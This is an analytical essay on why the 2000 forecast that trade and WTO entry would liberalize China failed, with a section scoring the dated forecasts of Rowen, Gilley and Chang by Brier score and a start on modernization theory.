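# Why the forecast that trade would liberalize China failed, and what it teaches AI forecasters

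## The 2000 trade vote and what its supporters predicted

In October 2000 the United States enacted a law granting China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR). The law ended the yearly decision on whether Chinese goods would keep ordinary low tariffs. It accompanied China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agree on common trade rules and settle disputes over them. China joined on 11 December 2001. Supporters argued mainly that the law would benefit exports and jobs. Many, especially President Bill Clinton, also argued that trade, private business and the internet would move China, a Communist one-party state, towards political freedom.

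That argument was part of engagement, the American policy from the 1990s to about 2017 of dealing with China through trade, diplomacy and shared institutions. In December 2017 the Trump administration declared the policy mistaken in its National Security Strategy. Thomas (2019) recounts in *Matters of Record* that the administration blamed a belief that supporting China's rise and integration would liberalize the country. Former officials and scholars have since argued over what the policy's supporters had predicted. The outcome in China is already known, and forecasters now make similar claims about artificial intelligence (AI), for instance that exporting it will spread democracy or that it will entrench autocracy.

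People in this debate often treat political liberalization and democratization as the same outcome. Political liberalization means more freedom in speech, association and law under any form of government. Democratization means a change to choosing rulers in competitive elections. A place can have much of one and little of the other. In its last colonial decades, Hong Kong had a free press and independent courts, but London appointed its governor.

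### What Congress decided

The yearly decision came from the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration unless the president granted a waiver. Each waiver lasted a year, and Congress had 60 session days to pass legislation disapproving it (RFE/RL 1997). Congress did not have to act, but it had taken up a disapproval resolution on China every year since 1990, according to *Why Normal Trade With China Should Continue* (Yates 1999), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, estimated that losing normal trade status would raise the average tariff on Chinese goods from 4 percent to more than 40 percent.

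The older name for the status, "most favored nation" (MFN), made it sound like a privilege. Secretary of State Albright (1997) pointed out in *China MFN*, her testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, that it was the standard treatment for virtually every country, including many with which the United States had serious disagreements.

After the Chinese army crushed the student-led protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, many members of Congress wanted to use China's tariff status to press it on human rights. In *Building a New Consensus on China*, a speech he gave as Clinton's national security adviser, Berger (1997) recalled that a 1992 attempt to tie the status to human rights won 60 votes in the Senate and 409 in the House. He called the link unworkable because it threatened to destroy the relationship in order to improve it. The Clinton administration dropped the link within two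 years of taking office.

According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Accession of China to the WTO* (2000), China applied to join the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in July 1986. Candidates must negotiate with each existing member that asks for terms, and China reached its agreement with the United States in November 1999. It promised to cut tariffs by half or more within five years, and to let American firms sell and distribute goods in China without moving factories there or handing over technology. The United States promised to keep its market as open as it already was. But WTO members must give one another normal trade treatment unconditionally, and China's status, which Congress could cancel every summer, did not meet that standard. If the United States kept the yearly review, China could withhold its new concessions from American firms while giving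 them to everyone else. PNTR removed this obstacle by making China's status permanent.

China would join the WTO once it had settled terms with its remaining trading partners, however Congress voted, and the bill's advocates said so repeatedly. This limits how much political change anyone could credit to the vote itself. The arguments about freedom in China concerned WTO accession and the wider opening of the economy, which would have gone ahead, perhaps less smoothly, if Congress had voted no.

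The magazine America observed that opponents in the House debate objected to making China's trade status permanent, which would give up the leverage of a yearly review, and not to trade with China itself. Robert Kapp, president of the U.S.-China Business Council, a group of more than 250 companies, answered the bill's opponents at a U.S. Senate hearing on 11 April 2000. He argued that if China was as bad after twenty years of annual reviews as they said, the reviews had failed by their own standard, and he saw no reason to prescribe more of them.

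The House passed the bill on 24 May 2000 by 237 votes to 197, and the Senate followed on 19 September by 83 to 15. Clinton signed it on 10 October. *Remarks by the President, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright* (Clinton, Albright and colleagues, 2000), the transcript of the ceremony, shows that China had not yet finished its WTO negotiations and that the speakers knew the law would have no effect until it did.

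### The causal argument in Clinton's speech of 8 March 2000

On the day he sent the bill to Congress, Clinton made the fullest public case for it in a speech at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. CFR Education's teaching collection *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* presents the speech as the clearest version of his theory that economic integration would eventually lead to political liberalization. The text, *Remarks by President Clinton on U.S.-China Trade Relations*, gives four ways this might happen.

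One mechanism relied on prosperity and private ambition. Clinton said that by joining the WTO, China was agreeing to import economic freedom, which he counted among democracy's most cherished values. He said China's best people were already starting companies or moving to foreign employers. Once individuals could realize their dreams, he predicted, "they will demand a greater say." Nothing in this argument explains why a government that did not want to share power would respond to that demand by sharing it.

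Clinton also predicted that trade would weaken the state's hold over daily life. In the past, he said, nearly every citizen lived in government housing, worked in a government factory or on a government farm, and read government newspapers, while state workplaces also ran the schools, clinics and food shops. He called this system a big source of the Communist Party's power. He expected foreign competition to shrink the state firms and their workers to leave, so that the government would no longer be "everyone's employer, landlord, shopkeeper and nanny". It would then have fewer ways to control people, which he said "may" lead to very profound change.

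Clinton's example was Shenyang, an industrial city where old state plants were closing. The city could not pay a bonus that Beijing had announced for the fiftieth anniversary of communist rule, and a large protest followed. The local government then allowed some voting in local elections, though the party still chose the candidates and decided who could vote. Clinton quoted a local party official who explained that letting the masses have a say would "improve social control". Clinton predicted that the official would sooner or later find that the genie of freedom would not go back into the bottle. The official's explanation supports a different forecast, that limited voting helps a ruling party stay in power, and Clinton gave no reason in the speech to prefer his own.

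The third mechanism was the internet. Clinton reported that the number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year and would pass 20 million in 2000. He said WTO membership would remove tariffs on information technology by 2005, making the equipment even cheaper. He acknowledged that the Chinese government was trying to crack down on the internet, but compared the effort to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He argued that the crackdown only proved how real the changes were and how much they threatened the status quo. By that reasoning, both an open internet and a censored one would confirm the forecast, so no observation could have counted against it.

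Finally, supporters predicted that WTO membership would bind the Chinese government to outside rules. For the first time, some of its most important decisions would come before an international body with binding dispute settlement. Clinton acknowledged that members did not always comply. He mentioned the long disputes over bananas and beef, and a recent ruling that his own government thought plainly wrong. He claimed only that a system of rules among 135 nations was better than none. Others in the administration went further. An official text of 9 May 2000, distributed by USInfo (2000), stated that accession would promote the rule of law in many fields where state power dominated, and noted that some Chinese and Hong Kong democrats saw accession as a foundation for broader reform.

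All four rest on a claim about factions in Beijing. Clinton said China's leaders knew that opening the market risked unemployment, unrest and greater demand for freedom, and had chosen reform anyway. He argued that rejecting the bill would help the hard-liners. He cited the support of Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, and Ren Wanding, a veteran dissident whom the authorities had jailed more than once, because both had every reason to recognize a bad deal.

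Clinton also made significant hedges in the speech. He said that membership would not create a free society in China overnight and that it "doesn't guarantee that it will choose political reform". Change would come only from internal pressure together with external validation of the human rights struggle, by which he meant continued support and criticism from abroad. Yet just before the remark about guarantees, he made the strongest claim in the speech, that in the knowledge economy, economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand."

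Listeners could take away either sentence, as later critics and defenders of the policy have done. The two are compatible, because if innovation and political empowerment must go together, China could still refuse reform but would then forgo an innovative economy. Clinton was therefore predicting that China could not have an innovative economy without political reform. This was a bold prediction, though he did not define "political empowerment" or say when anyone should check it.

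Clinton was surest about what would happen if the United States turned its back on China. He said that doing so would "almost certainly" push the country in the wrong direction. He had made the same argument a week earlier to employees of an internet company in Virginia. In that speech, *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered "Of course we don't". He closed by calling the internet "inevitably" an instrument of human liberty, in China as elsewhere, provided that the United States kept reaching out.

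### What other officials said

Most of the administration's earlier statements were more cautious. Albright told senators in 1997 that she hoped economic and social integration would have a liberalizing effect on political practice, but that progress would be "gradual, at best," and was "by no means inevitable" because of the nature of China's government. She said openness created conditions that brave people could use.

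Berger, speaking four days before her, came about as close as any official did to stating odds. He asked whether China could build a modern economy in the information age without empowering its people, decentralizing decisions and giving citizens more choices, and answered, "Possible -- but I doubt it". He also said that a policy of long engagement offered a "far greater chance" of a more open society than isolation did, though he called the results far from pre-ordained. In the same speech, he gave evidence against the theory when he noted that many people in the late 1980s had expected economic reform to bring political reform, and that it had failed to do so.

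In November 1999, George W. Bush, then campaigning for the presidency, argued that economic freedom creates habits of liberty, which create expectations of democracy. He said there were "no guarantees" but pointed to good examples "from Chile to Taiwan". Trade freely, he concluded, "and time is on our side" (quoted in Johnston 2019, *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*). Chile and Taiwan both became democracies, but a fair sample would also have included countries that grew richer and stayed authoritarian.

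Bush's deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, went further in September 2005. In *Whither China* (2005), the speech in which he urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system, he said that closed politics "cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society" and was "simply not sustainable". He predicted that better-off Chinese would want a greater say and that pressure for reform would build. He thought the party was taking a risk and making a mistake by trying to keep its monopoly on power through growth and nationalism. He did not hedge his forecast, but he gave no date for it either, so no number of years of closed politics could prove it wrong.

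Kapp supported the bill but refused to argue that it would liberalize China politically. In written testimony to the U.S. Senate, he said PNTR would not create "a multi-party electoral democracy in Beijing", establish judicial review or get anyone out of jail. He thought the economic terms were reason enough to pass the bill, and he warned against attributing miraculous powers to it. Business groups did not all share his caution. The Committee for Economic Development, a business-led policy group, promised in *The Case for Permanent Normal Trade Relations with China* that engagement "will bring about much needed social and economic change in China", though that phrase does not mention political change.

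Members of Congress hedged less. At the signing ceremony, Representative Bill Archer, who chaired the House committee responsible for trade, said that Americans knew the agreement was good for "the development of democracy in China". He added that history had shown that no government can withstand individuals driven by the taste of freedom. Clinton, speaking after him, said that trade would not "in and of itself" lead China to make all the choices that Americans wanted.

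### The dispute over whether there was a forecast

In early 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials, published *The China Reckoning* in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that American policymakers of both parties had held on to their expectations about China's economics, domestic politics and foreign policy while evidence against those expectations piled up. They wrote that supporters of engagement "foresaw inevitable and increasing openness in China", but that neither diplomacy nor commerce had delivered it. The U.S. Trade Representative had also stated in January 2018 that the United States "erred" in backing China's WTO entry, according to Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018).

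Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, replied that the critics were attacking a caricature. He distinguished three changes that engagement might have brought. He argued that officials did expect Chinese society to liberalize, with people wanting more economic freedom, more choice in how they lived and a more responsive government. They thought political liberalization was uncertain and dependent on the party's interests and continued pressure from abroad. They did not generally expect democratization, and neither it nor political liberalization was their main test of success. Johnston relies on Albright, Berger and Kapp, and on the recollections of diplomats such as Chas Freeman, who wrote that American policy aimed almost entirely at China's conduct abroad and hardly at its constitutional order.

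Thomas, an analyst at the Paulson Institute's research group MacroPolo, reached a similar view after reading more of Clinton's speeches and strategy documents. The March 2000 speech was the last of Clinton's four major addresses on China. In the second, in June 1998, he said he did not believe that commerce alone "will inevitably lead to greater openness and freedom". In the third, in April 1999, he warned against assuming that engagement alone would produce political reform. In his seven National Security Strategies, Clinton sought progress on human rights in China but never set its democratization as a goal. Thomas finds it plausible that Clinton relied more on emotive arguments in the fourth speech because he needed votes from a skeptical Congress.

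This is good evidence for Johnston and Thomas's main point, that engagement had many purposes and that its designers seldom expected elections in Beijing. It is a weaker defense of what people said in public. Johnston covers only the executive branch, because critics blame a government strategy, and so leaves out Archer and the rest of Congress, which made the decision. He also has to explain away some awkward statements. In early 1997 Clinton said that nobody in China could hold back the spirit of liberty, "just as, eventually, the Berlin Wall fell", and added "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as a forecast of pressure on the regime, not of democracy, but the fall of the Berlin Wall is an odd comparison for a regime that survives pressure. One of his own footnotes records Berger saying in October 2000 that a North American trade pact had eroded the economic base of one-party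 rule in Mexico, where the ruling party had lost the presidency that July, and that WTO membership could "help do the same in China".

Johnston's account has another difficulty. He holds that officials thought political liberalization depended on outside pressure over human rights, but also that such pressure was a low priority and Washington applied little of it. If both claims are true, officials who believed their own theory had reason to expect very little political liberalization, which the confident passages of 2000 did not convey.

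Johnston credits the officials with one fairly accurate forecast, that social attitudes would liberalize. Surveys find that young, educated city dwellers and people who work in joint ventures or have contact with the outside world tend to hold more liberal and less nationalist views than other Chinese. However, these surveys compare groups, and people who already held such views may have been more likely to seek out foreign contact.

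### Sorting the statements

Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish what each speaker was claiming. A speaker could predict that something would happen, claim that a policy made it more likely, or express hope for it without claiming either.

| Speaker | Claim | Outcome in question | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, early 1997 | The spirit of liberty will grow; "inevitable" | Unclear: society or regime | Flat prediction |
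| Berger, June 1997 | Engagement gives a "far greater chance" of a more open society | Political liberalization | Comparative claim |
| Albright, June 1997 | Integration may have a liberalizing effect | Political liberalization | Hope |
| George H. W. Bush, 1998 | With commercial incentives, the move to democracy "becomes inexorable" | Democratization | Flat prediction |
| George W. Bush, 1999 | Habits of liberty create expectations of democracy; "no guarantees" | Popular demand for democracy | Flat on demand, open on result |
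| Clinton, 8 March 2000 | WTO entry will move China further in the right direction than rejection would | Political liberalization | Comparative claim |
| Clinton, 8 March 2000 | Innovation and political empowerment "inevitably" go together | Undefined "empowerment" | Flat prediction |
| Kapp, April 2000 | PNTR will not create a multi-party democracy | Democratization | Flat prediction, in the negative |
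| Archer, October 2000 | No government can withstand people with a taste of freedom | Regime change, by implication | Flat prediction |
| Zoellick, 2005 | Closed politics cannot be permanent | Political liberalization | Flat prediction, without a date |

Thomas quotes the elder Bush's line from a book Bush published in 1998, five years after leaving office. Of the American presidents in the group, Bush, a Republican, made the plainest forecast of Chinese democracy, and he was not trying to pass a bill when he made it.

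Campbell and Ratner are right that prominent Americans, including Clinton, called political change in China inevitable. But as their critics correctly point out, this was not the settled view of the officials who ran the policy, and Clinton had denied in 1998 that trade alone would bring such change. Still, people who felt misled had some reason to, because at least some of the audience heard a forecast at the time. At another U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, an opponent complained that many in Washington had "deluded themselves" into thinking a trade deal would transform the Communist dictatorship.

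Suppose that WTO entry raised the chance of substantial political liberalization in China by 2020 from 10 percent to 20 percent. Clinton's claim that entry made liberalization more likely would then have been correct, even though the most likely result was still no liberalization. Whether China reformed therefore cannot by itself prove or refute that claim. Testing it requires an estimate of what China would have become without engagement, and both camps mostly offer scenarios instead. Johnston imagines a less integrated, heavily militarized and hostile China, while the critics he answers imagine a United States that began to compete two decades earlier. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a 'Reckoning'?*, a 2018 exchange among China specialists, argued that disappointment with how China turned out proves the policy failed only if the United States had the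 power to decide the outcome, the policy had no successes, and the outcome is final.

Flat predictions are easier to check, provided they name an outcome and a time. The officials' predictions mostly named neither. None gave a year, and Berger's "I doubt it" was the closest any of them came to a probability. A few scholars did give years.

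## What happened in China and how the dated forecasts scored

In the fall of 1996 Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford University, forecast that Freedom House would rate China at least "Partly Free" by 2015. Freedom House, an American organization that promotes democracy, scores countries every year on political rights, such as competitive elections, and on civil liberties, such as a free press and fair trials, and sorts them into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Unlike the officials, Rowen had named a measure and a year. In April 2001, months before China joined the WTO, *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (Rowen, 2001) updated his argument and listed the changes he thought were leading China toward that rating. His list is a useful baseline for what came next.

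### The political record since 2001

Rowen found several signs of loosening. According to the state news agency, villagers had directly elected more than 60 percent of China's nearly one million village committees by 1997. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, had always approved what the Communist Party put before it, but in 1995 only 64 percent of its voting members supported one of the party's choices for vice premier. China had about 3,000 lawyers when economic reform began and 110,000 by 1997. When an explosion killed 42 people at a school in Jiangxi province in 2001, the premier repeated an official story blaming a madman with explosives. He publicly apologized for it after the press reported that the pupils had been making fireworks.

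Rowen also reported contrary evidence. Party committees, which villagers did not elect, still decided the most important questions, such as who could use land. In one Shandong village, police arrested the new chief and his three deputies two weeks after they had defeated the official candidates. According to a 1995 report, the courts convicted 99.7 percent of defendants. The authorities had also sent at least 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement to labor camps without trial.

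Some of the loosening continued under Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012. ChinaFile's *A Little Leap Forward*, an essay from his early years in office, described peasant protests, strikes and noisy argument online. It listed a peaceful move to democracy, a military coup and violent upheaval among the possible outcomes over the next decade or two. Tiezzi (2025) reports in The Diplomat that many Chinese are now nostalgic for the late 2000s.

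But the tightening began before Hu left office. In a 2015 essay in American Diplomacy, Paul Levine quotes the political scientist Susan Shirk as saying that censorship tightened before the 2008 Beijing Olympics and "never relaxed after that". Unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang in 2008 gave the party another reason to tighten control. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also found that space for free expression and independent groups began to close systematically after the Olympics.

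Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. Tiezzi recalls that many analysts took him for a moderate or even a reformer. Within weeks, though, censors had rewritten the New Year editorial of Southern Weekly, a liberal-leaning newspaper, without telling its staff. Later in 2013 the party issued a confidential directive, Document 9, that banned discussion of seven "dangerous" subjects. Gilley (2019), in *The Young and the Restless*, lists them as civil society, human rights, universal values, press freedom, judicial independence, the country's new economic elite and the party's past mistakes. American supporters of engagement had hoped trade would encourage several of these. A court sentenced Gao Yu, a 71-year-old journalist who had reported on the directive, to seven years in prison.

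The government then passed laws on cybersecurity and foreign nonprofit groups. Freedom House's *China* report for 2016 noted that these laws, along with heavy sentences for human rights lawyers and bloggers, were chilling even private conversation. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the president's two-term limit. Two years earlier, a scholar whom Gilley quotes had called that limit "highly institutionalized". Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023, when the legislature elected him unanimously. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, judges that these changes ended the collective leadership that the party had adopted to guard against the abuses of earlier rulers.

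Repression was harshest in Xinjiang, a region in the far west. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that the authorities there interned more than one million Uyghurs and members of other Turkic minorities. Beijing called the camps voluntary training centers, but leaked government documents described armed guards with orders to shoot anyone who escaped. The camps reportedly closed by 2020, and the International Trade Union Confederation says former detainees ended up in prison or forced labor.

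Hong Kong had kept its free press and independent courts after Britain handed it back in 1997, but Beijing imposed a national security law there in June 2020, a year after mass protests. In December 2025 a Hong Kong court convicted Jimmy Lai, the founder of a pro-democracy newspaper that the authorities had forced to close.

By 2025 Rowen's signs of progress had mostly reversed. Village elections still took place, but Freedom House found that local officials often used intimidation, fraud or detention to keep independent candidates out. At least 50 journalists were in prison.

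### What the indexes show

Freedom House gave China 9 points out of 100 for 2025, the same as for 2024, and rated it Not Free. China scored minus 2 out of 40 for political rights and 11 for civil liberties. On political rights, it earned one point for its efforts against corruption and lost three because its government was deliberately changing the makeup of minority regions.

China scored 16 on this scale for 2015 (Freedom House 2016), 15 for 2016, 14 for 2017 and 11 for 2018. When Rowen made his forecast, though, the status depended on two ratings from 1 to 7, where 7 was the worst. China's civil liberties rating improved from 7 to 6 in 1998, while its political rights rating stayed at 7. Both ratings were unchanged in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2011* (2011) and in the report on 2015. They are too coarse to register the decline under Xi, but they show that China had made almost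 no progress towards Partly Free before he took over.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, offers a partly independent check. According to Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026), V-Dem combines the judgments of thousands of country experts into an index from 0 to 1 that covers elections, individual rights and limits on the executive. Johnston used V-Dem's data in 2019 to conclude that political and civil rights in China had hardly changed over the years of engagement and had regressed considerably in some areas under Xi. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) plots every country's scores for 2015 and 2025 and labels those that changed a lot, which include Hong Kong but not mainland China.

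V-Dem and Freedom House differ on how far China has fallen. V-Dem's indexes give a lot of weight to elections and checks on rulers, and China had very little of either to lose, so a crackdown on lawyers and journalists may hardly move them. Freedom House's 100-point scale leaves somewhat more room for such changes. But neither shows the improvement Rowen predicted.

### How the forecasts with dates did

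Rowen based his forecast on income. In the mid-1990s every country with an income above about $8,000 per person, except those that depended on oil exports, was at least Partly Free, and he expected China to come near or pass that level by 2015. In a short version of the forecast for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he predicted that China's freedom rating would then be about 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, the same as Taiwan's in 1984. He allowed that the regime might crack down again, or that China "might just be different". He also concluded that Washington should make China's normal trade status permanent.

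In the 2001 paper, Rowen recalculated China's future income and moved the date to 2020. He acknowledged that the date might seem to be slipping by a year every year, but attributed this to the correction rather than to any change in China. In *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010), a reprint of a 2007 article, he returned to 2015. He admitted that China's political rights rating was still at the worst level, but predicted that the country would "edge into" Partly Free by 2015 and be Free by 2025 if its economy and education kept growing as they had.

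All of these forecasts missed. Rowen seems to have made his 100-point scale by converting Freedom House's two ratings. By the same conversion, China's ratings of 7 and 6 for 2015 come to about 8, far below the 33 he predicted. China met the economic condition he attached to his 2025 forecast. Income per person grew about as much as he had projected, and the number of graduates rose enormously, but China stayed Not Free.

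Bruce Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University, argued in a 2004 book that China would make a democratic transition around 2020, and no later than 2030. The first date has passed without a transition, and the second is four years away. In a 2019 article Gilley stood by the forecast and described Communist China as ripe for a transition, but he also agreed with scholars whose large datasets showed that the regime was far more likely to survive than to make one. These views are hard to reconcile, because the scholars' finding puts the chance of a transition well below one half, and "no later than 2030" implies a much higher chance.

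Gilley defended himself by arguing that a forecast is only interesting before the odds shift, since anyone can predict a revolution once it has become likely. That is a good reason to write about an unlikely event, but a forecaster can still give it a probability of, say, 15 percent. Gilley also named signs to watch, and they have not supported his forecast. He thought demands within the elite for Xi to step down would grow as 2022 approached, possibly creating an opening for democracy, but Xi took a third term that year. He pointed to the light punishment of Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticized Xi, but in 2020 a court sentenced Ren to 18 years in prison.

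Pessimists about the regime forecast instead that it would collapse. Gordon Chang, a lawyer and columnist, published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001. He thought economic troubles would turn into social and political ones until the economy and the government both fell, and he wrote that "we are not far from that time". He gave the party about ten years, and when they were up, he moved the date to 2012. Levine observed in 2015 that Chang kept updating his timetable without changing his prediction.

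That same year David Shambaugh, a respected scholar of the party, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the "endgame" of communist rule had begun. His evidence included corruption, rich Chinese moving their money abroad, and repression under Xi, which he took as a sign of weakness. He gave no date, so nobody can score his forecast the way they can score Chang's.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
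|---|---|---|---|
| Rowen, 1996 and 2007 | China at least Partly Free | 2015 | Missed |
| Rowen, 2001 | China at least Partly Free | 2020 | Missed |
| Rowen, 2007 | China Free, if growth and education continue | 2025 | Missed |
| Gilley, 2004 | Democratic transition | Around 2020 | Missed |
| Gilley, 2004 | Democratic transition | 2030 | Open |
| Chang, 2001 | Communist Party loses power | About 2011 | Missed |
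| Chang, 2011 | Communist Party loses power | 2012 | Missed |

Rowen and Chang made much the same mistake. Both thought one-party rule and a market economy could not last long together, though they disagreed about whether the party would give way peacefully. Rowen held that a modern economy was "simply not compatible" with the control a Leninist party needs, and Chang believed the party could not survive the strains of opening up. Someone who had predicted that the party would still be in power and China would still be rated Not Free would have beaten both of them on every date in the table that has passed.

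### The Brier score

A forecast of "yes" or "no" can only be right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a probability, we can also measure how wrong it was. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 means that it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent always scores 0.25.

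Rowen called China "a good bet" to become Partly Free by 2015, but he never gave a probability. For illustration, suppose he meant 70 percent and a skeptic at the time would have said 10 percent. China did not become Partly Free, so the outcome is 0. Rowen's score would be (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and the skeptic's would be (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If China had become Partly Free, Rowen would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the skeptic 0.81.

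Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent and says so should expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they say 70 percent instead, they should expect 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.37. Any number other than the one they believe makes their expected score worse.

The score depends only on the final outcome, so Rowen would have received the same score if China had missed Partly Free by a single point. But a near miss would have supported his theory much more than what happened, which was no progress followed by decline.

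A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, would have been a better starting point than "a good bet". Freedom House reports that 71 percent of the countries it rated Not Free in 2005 have stayed Not Free. Nobody could have known this in 2005, but a forecaster who did, and who knew nothing else about China, might have put the chance that China would be at least Partly Free in 2025 at 29 percent, which scores 0.08. Those twenty years were also a bad time for freedom worldwide, and someone writing in 1996, soon after the Soviet bloc fell, would have found a more encouraging base rate. But that rate would still have covered all Not Free countries, few of which had a ruling party as well organized as China's.

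### Was the forecast unlucky?

A forecaster can give a sensible probability and the less likely outcome can still happen. Perhaps China was likely to liberalize, and chance events, above all the choice of Xi as leader, prevented it.

Jude Blanchette, a China analyst, made the best case for this in his Cato Unbound essay. He argued that Americans had not simply misread China, since many Chinese officials and intellectuals had also seen a path to reform, and that the party changed course in the mid-2000s because of particular events. The Olympics fed nationalism, and the global financial crisis discredited economic reformers. Uprisings in former communist countries and Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto by Chinese dissidents, made leaders afraid of being overthrown. The scandal around Bo Xilai, an ambitious regional party boss, exposed splits among top leaders. Blanchette also thinks China might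 well be on a different path if Li Keqiang, later Xi's premier, had beaten Xi in the succession contest at the 2007 party congress.

Blanchette is probably right that individuals mattered. Another leader might well have kept the term limits or not interned a million people in Xinjiang. But Blanchette himself says that China still might not have become "democratic or liberal" under Li, and Rowen's forecast needed a large change. Freedom House counted a country as Partly Free if its two ratings averaged 5 or better. For 2010, with Hu still in charge, China's 7 and 6 averaged 6.5. To reach the threshold by 2015, it needed to improve by three points across the two ratings in five years, after improving by one in the previous fourteen. Xi can explain much of the fall from 16 points to 9, but China was already far from Partly Free when he took power.

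A forecaster probably could not have dismissed the events on Blanchette's list as bad luck, either. Several were signs of the pressures Rowen was counting on, such as dissidents organizing and authoritarian governments falling elsewhere. The party saw them as threats and tightened its control. Ruling parties commonly respond to pressure for freedom by suppressing it, and anyone forecasting the party's future in 1996 had the example of Tiananmen, only seven years before. Rowen knew about Tiananmen but treated it as a short interruption, after which growth had recovered.

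The argument from chance also doesn't justify the forecast's confidence. If China's path depended on which of two men won a contest inside the party, nobody in 1996 had good grounds for confidence about 2015, and the forecast should have given a lower probability or a much wider range of dates.

The surveys Johnston cites suggest that Rowen was partly right about Chinese society. Gilley describes evidence from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, that support for individualism, efficiency and advancement by merit has surged in China, but support for civil rights and political participation has not kept pace. In 2007 Rowen reported that 74 percent of Chinese respondents preferred a free-market economy and that confidence in the government was high. People can want more choice in their own lives without wanting to replace their rulers, and even if they do want to, their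 rulers may not let them.

### What if the United States had not engaged?

Supporters of engagement can reply that China would have been even less free without it. In Johnston's scenario, a hostile China shut out of world markets subverts neighboring governments, presses harder for control of Taiwan and helps North Korea and Iran with their nuclear programs. He thinks this is at least as plausible as the critics' scenario.

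Johnston's scenario is mainly about how China would have behaved abroad. He asks whether a China without engagement would have been more or less socially liberal, but he doesn't work out an answer or estimate the probability of his scenario. Without engagement, Chinese people might well have been poorer and more isolated. It is harder to say whether they would have had fewer political rights, because they had few by 2025 even with engagement.

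Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried to make this kind of reasoning more disciplined. They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and sorted opinion about China into four schools by how aggressive and capable each thought the country was. They then estimated the probability that each school would give to five possible futures, such as a Chinese military attack within ten years. Finally, they supposed that one past event had gone differently, for instance that the United States had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, and estimated how far each school would revise its forecasts.

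The forecasts changed surprisingly little. Even among the people most worried about China, supposing that Taiwan had spent more on its defense lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese attack only from 39 to 32 percent. None of the changes turned a likely future into an unlikely one. The authors suggest that many events seen as turning points in the relationship were not.

This is weak evidence about engagement. The authors estimated the experts' probabilities from their interviews and writings, and the experts' beliefs about an alternative past can be wrong. They also did not test China's entry into the WTO, and they acknowledge that critics might reasonably say they should have. But the method requires people to state how much they think a policy mattered, which neither Johnston nor the critics of engagement have done. Someone who blames or credits the trade deal could be asked for the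 probability that China would be Partly Free by 2020 with WTO entry and the probability without it.

Forecasts stated as probabilities let us calculate how much the result should change our minds. Suppose we had initially found the two illustrative forecasts for 2015, Rowen's 70 percent and the skeptic's 10 percent, equally believable. China had a 30 percent chance of staying Not Free if Rowen was right and a 90 percent chance if the skeptic was right. The actual result was therefore three times as likely on the skeptic's view, so we should now give the skeptic's number a 75 percent chance of being the better one and Rowen's 25 percent. That is a substantial change, but Rowen's forecast could still have been sound and the result bad luck. Someone who had called the change inevitable, and meant 99 percent, would lose much more credibility, because the result was 90 times as likely on the skeptic's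 view.

Rowen's further misses add less evidence than they seem to, because his forecasts for 2015, 2020 and 2025 weren't three independent tests. They were all about one country and one theory, and if China was Not Free in 2015, it was always likely to be Not Free in 2020 as well.

The arithmetic is different for a comparative claim. Suppose one person believes WTO entry raised the chance of liberalization from 10 to 20 percent, and another believes it made no difference and left the chance at 10. The first should have expected no liberalization with a probability of 80 percent, and the second with a probability of 90. If we initially found them equally believable, China's failure to liberalize should lower our confidence in the first person only from 50 to about 47 percent, so one country's history gives us little basis for choosing between these two views.

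China's failure to liberalize can be stronger evidence against a forecast if the forecast assumed that trade had a large effect. If one person thought that WTO entry raised the chance of liberalization from 10 to 70 percent, another thought it had no effect, and we considered them equally likely to be right, the first person's chance of being right would now fall from 50 to 25 percent. So the record since 2001 counts heavily against anyone who expected trade to transform Chinese politics, and hardly at all against someone who thought it would help a little.

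## Whether rising incomes bring democracy

Rowen's dates depended on modernization theory, the view that rising income and education lead countries to democracy. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave the theory its classic form in 1959. He found that richer countries were more often democracies, and argued that industry, cities, wealth and schooling advance together and bring democracy. Later writers described a mechanism much like Clinton's. They argued that as an economy grows more complex, the government can no longer run it by command, workers gain knowledge that officials lack, and new groups organize and push for power.

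In his best-known sentence, Lipset claimed only that the richer a country is, the better its chances to "sustain democracy", which applies to countries that are already democracies. For China, the question that mattered was a separate one, whether wealth also turns dictatorships into democracies.

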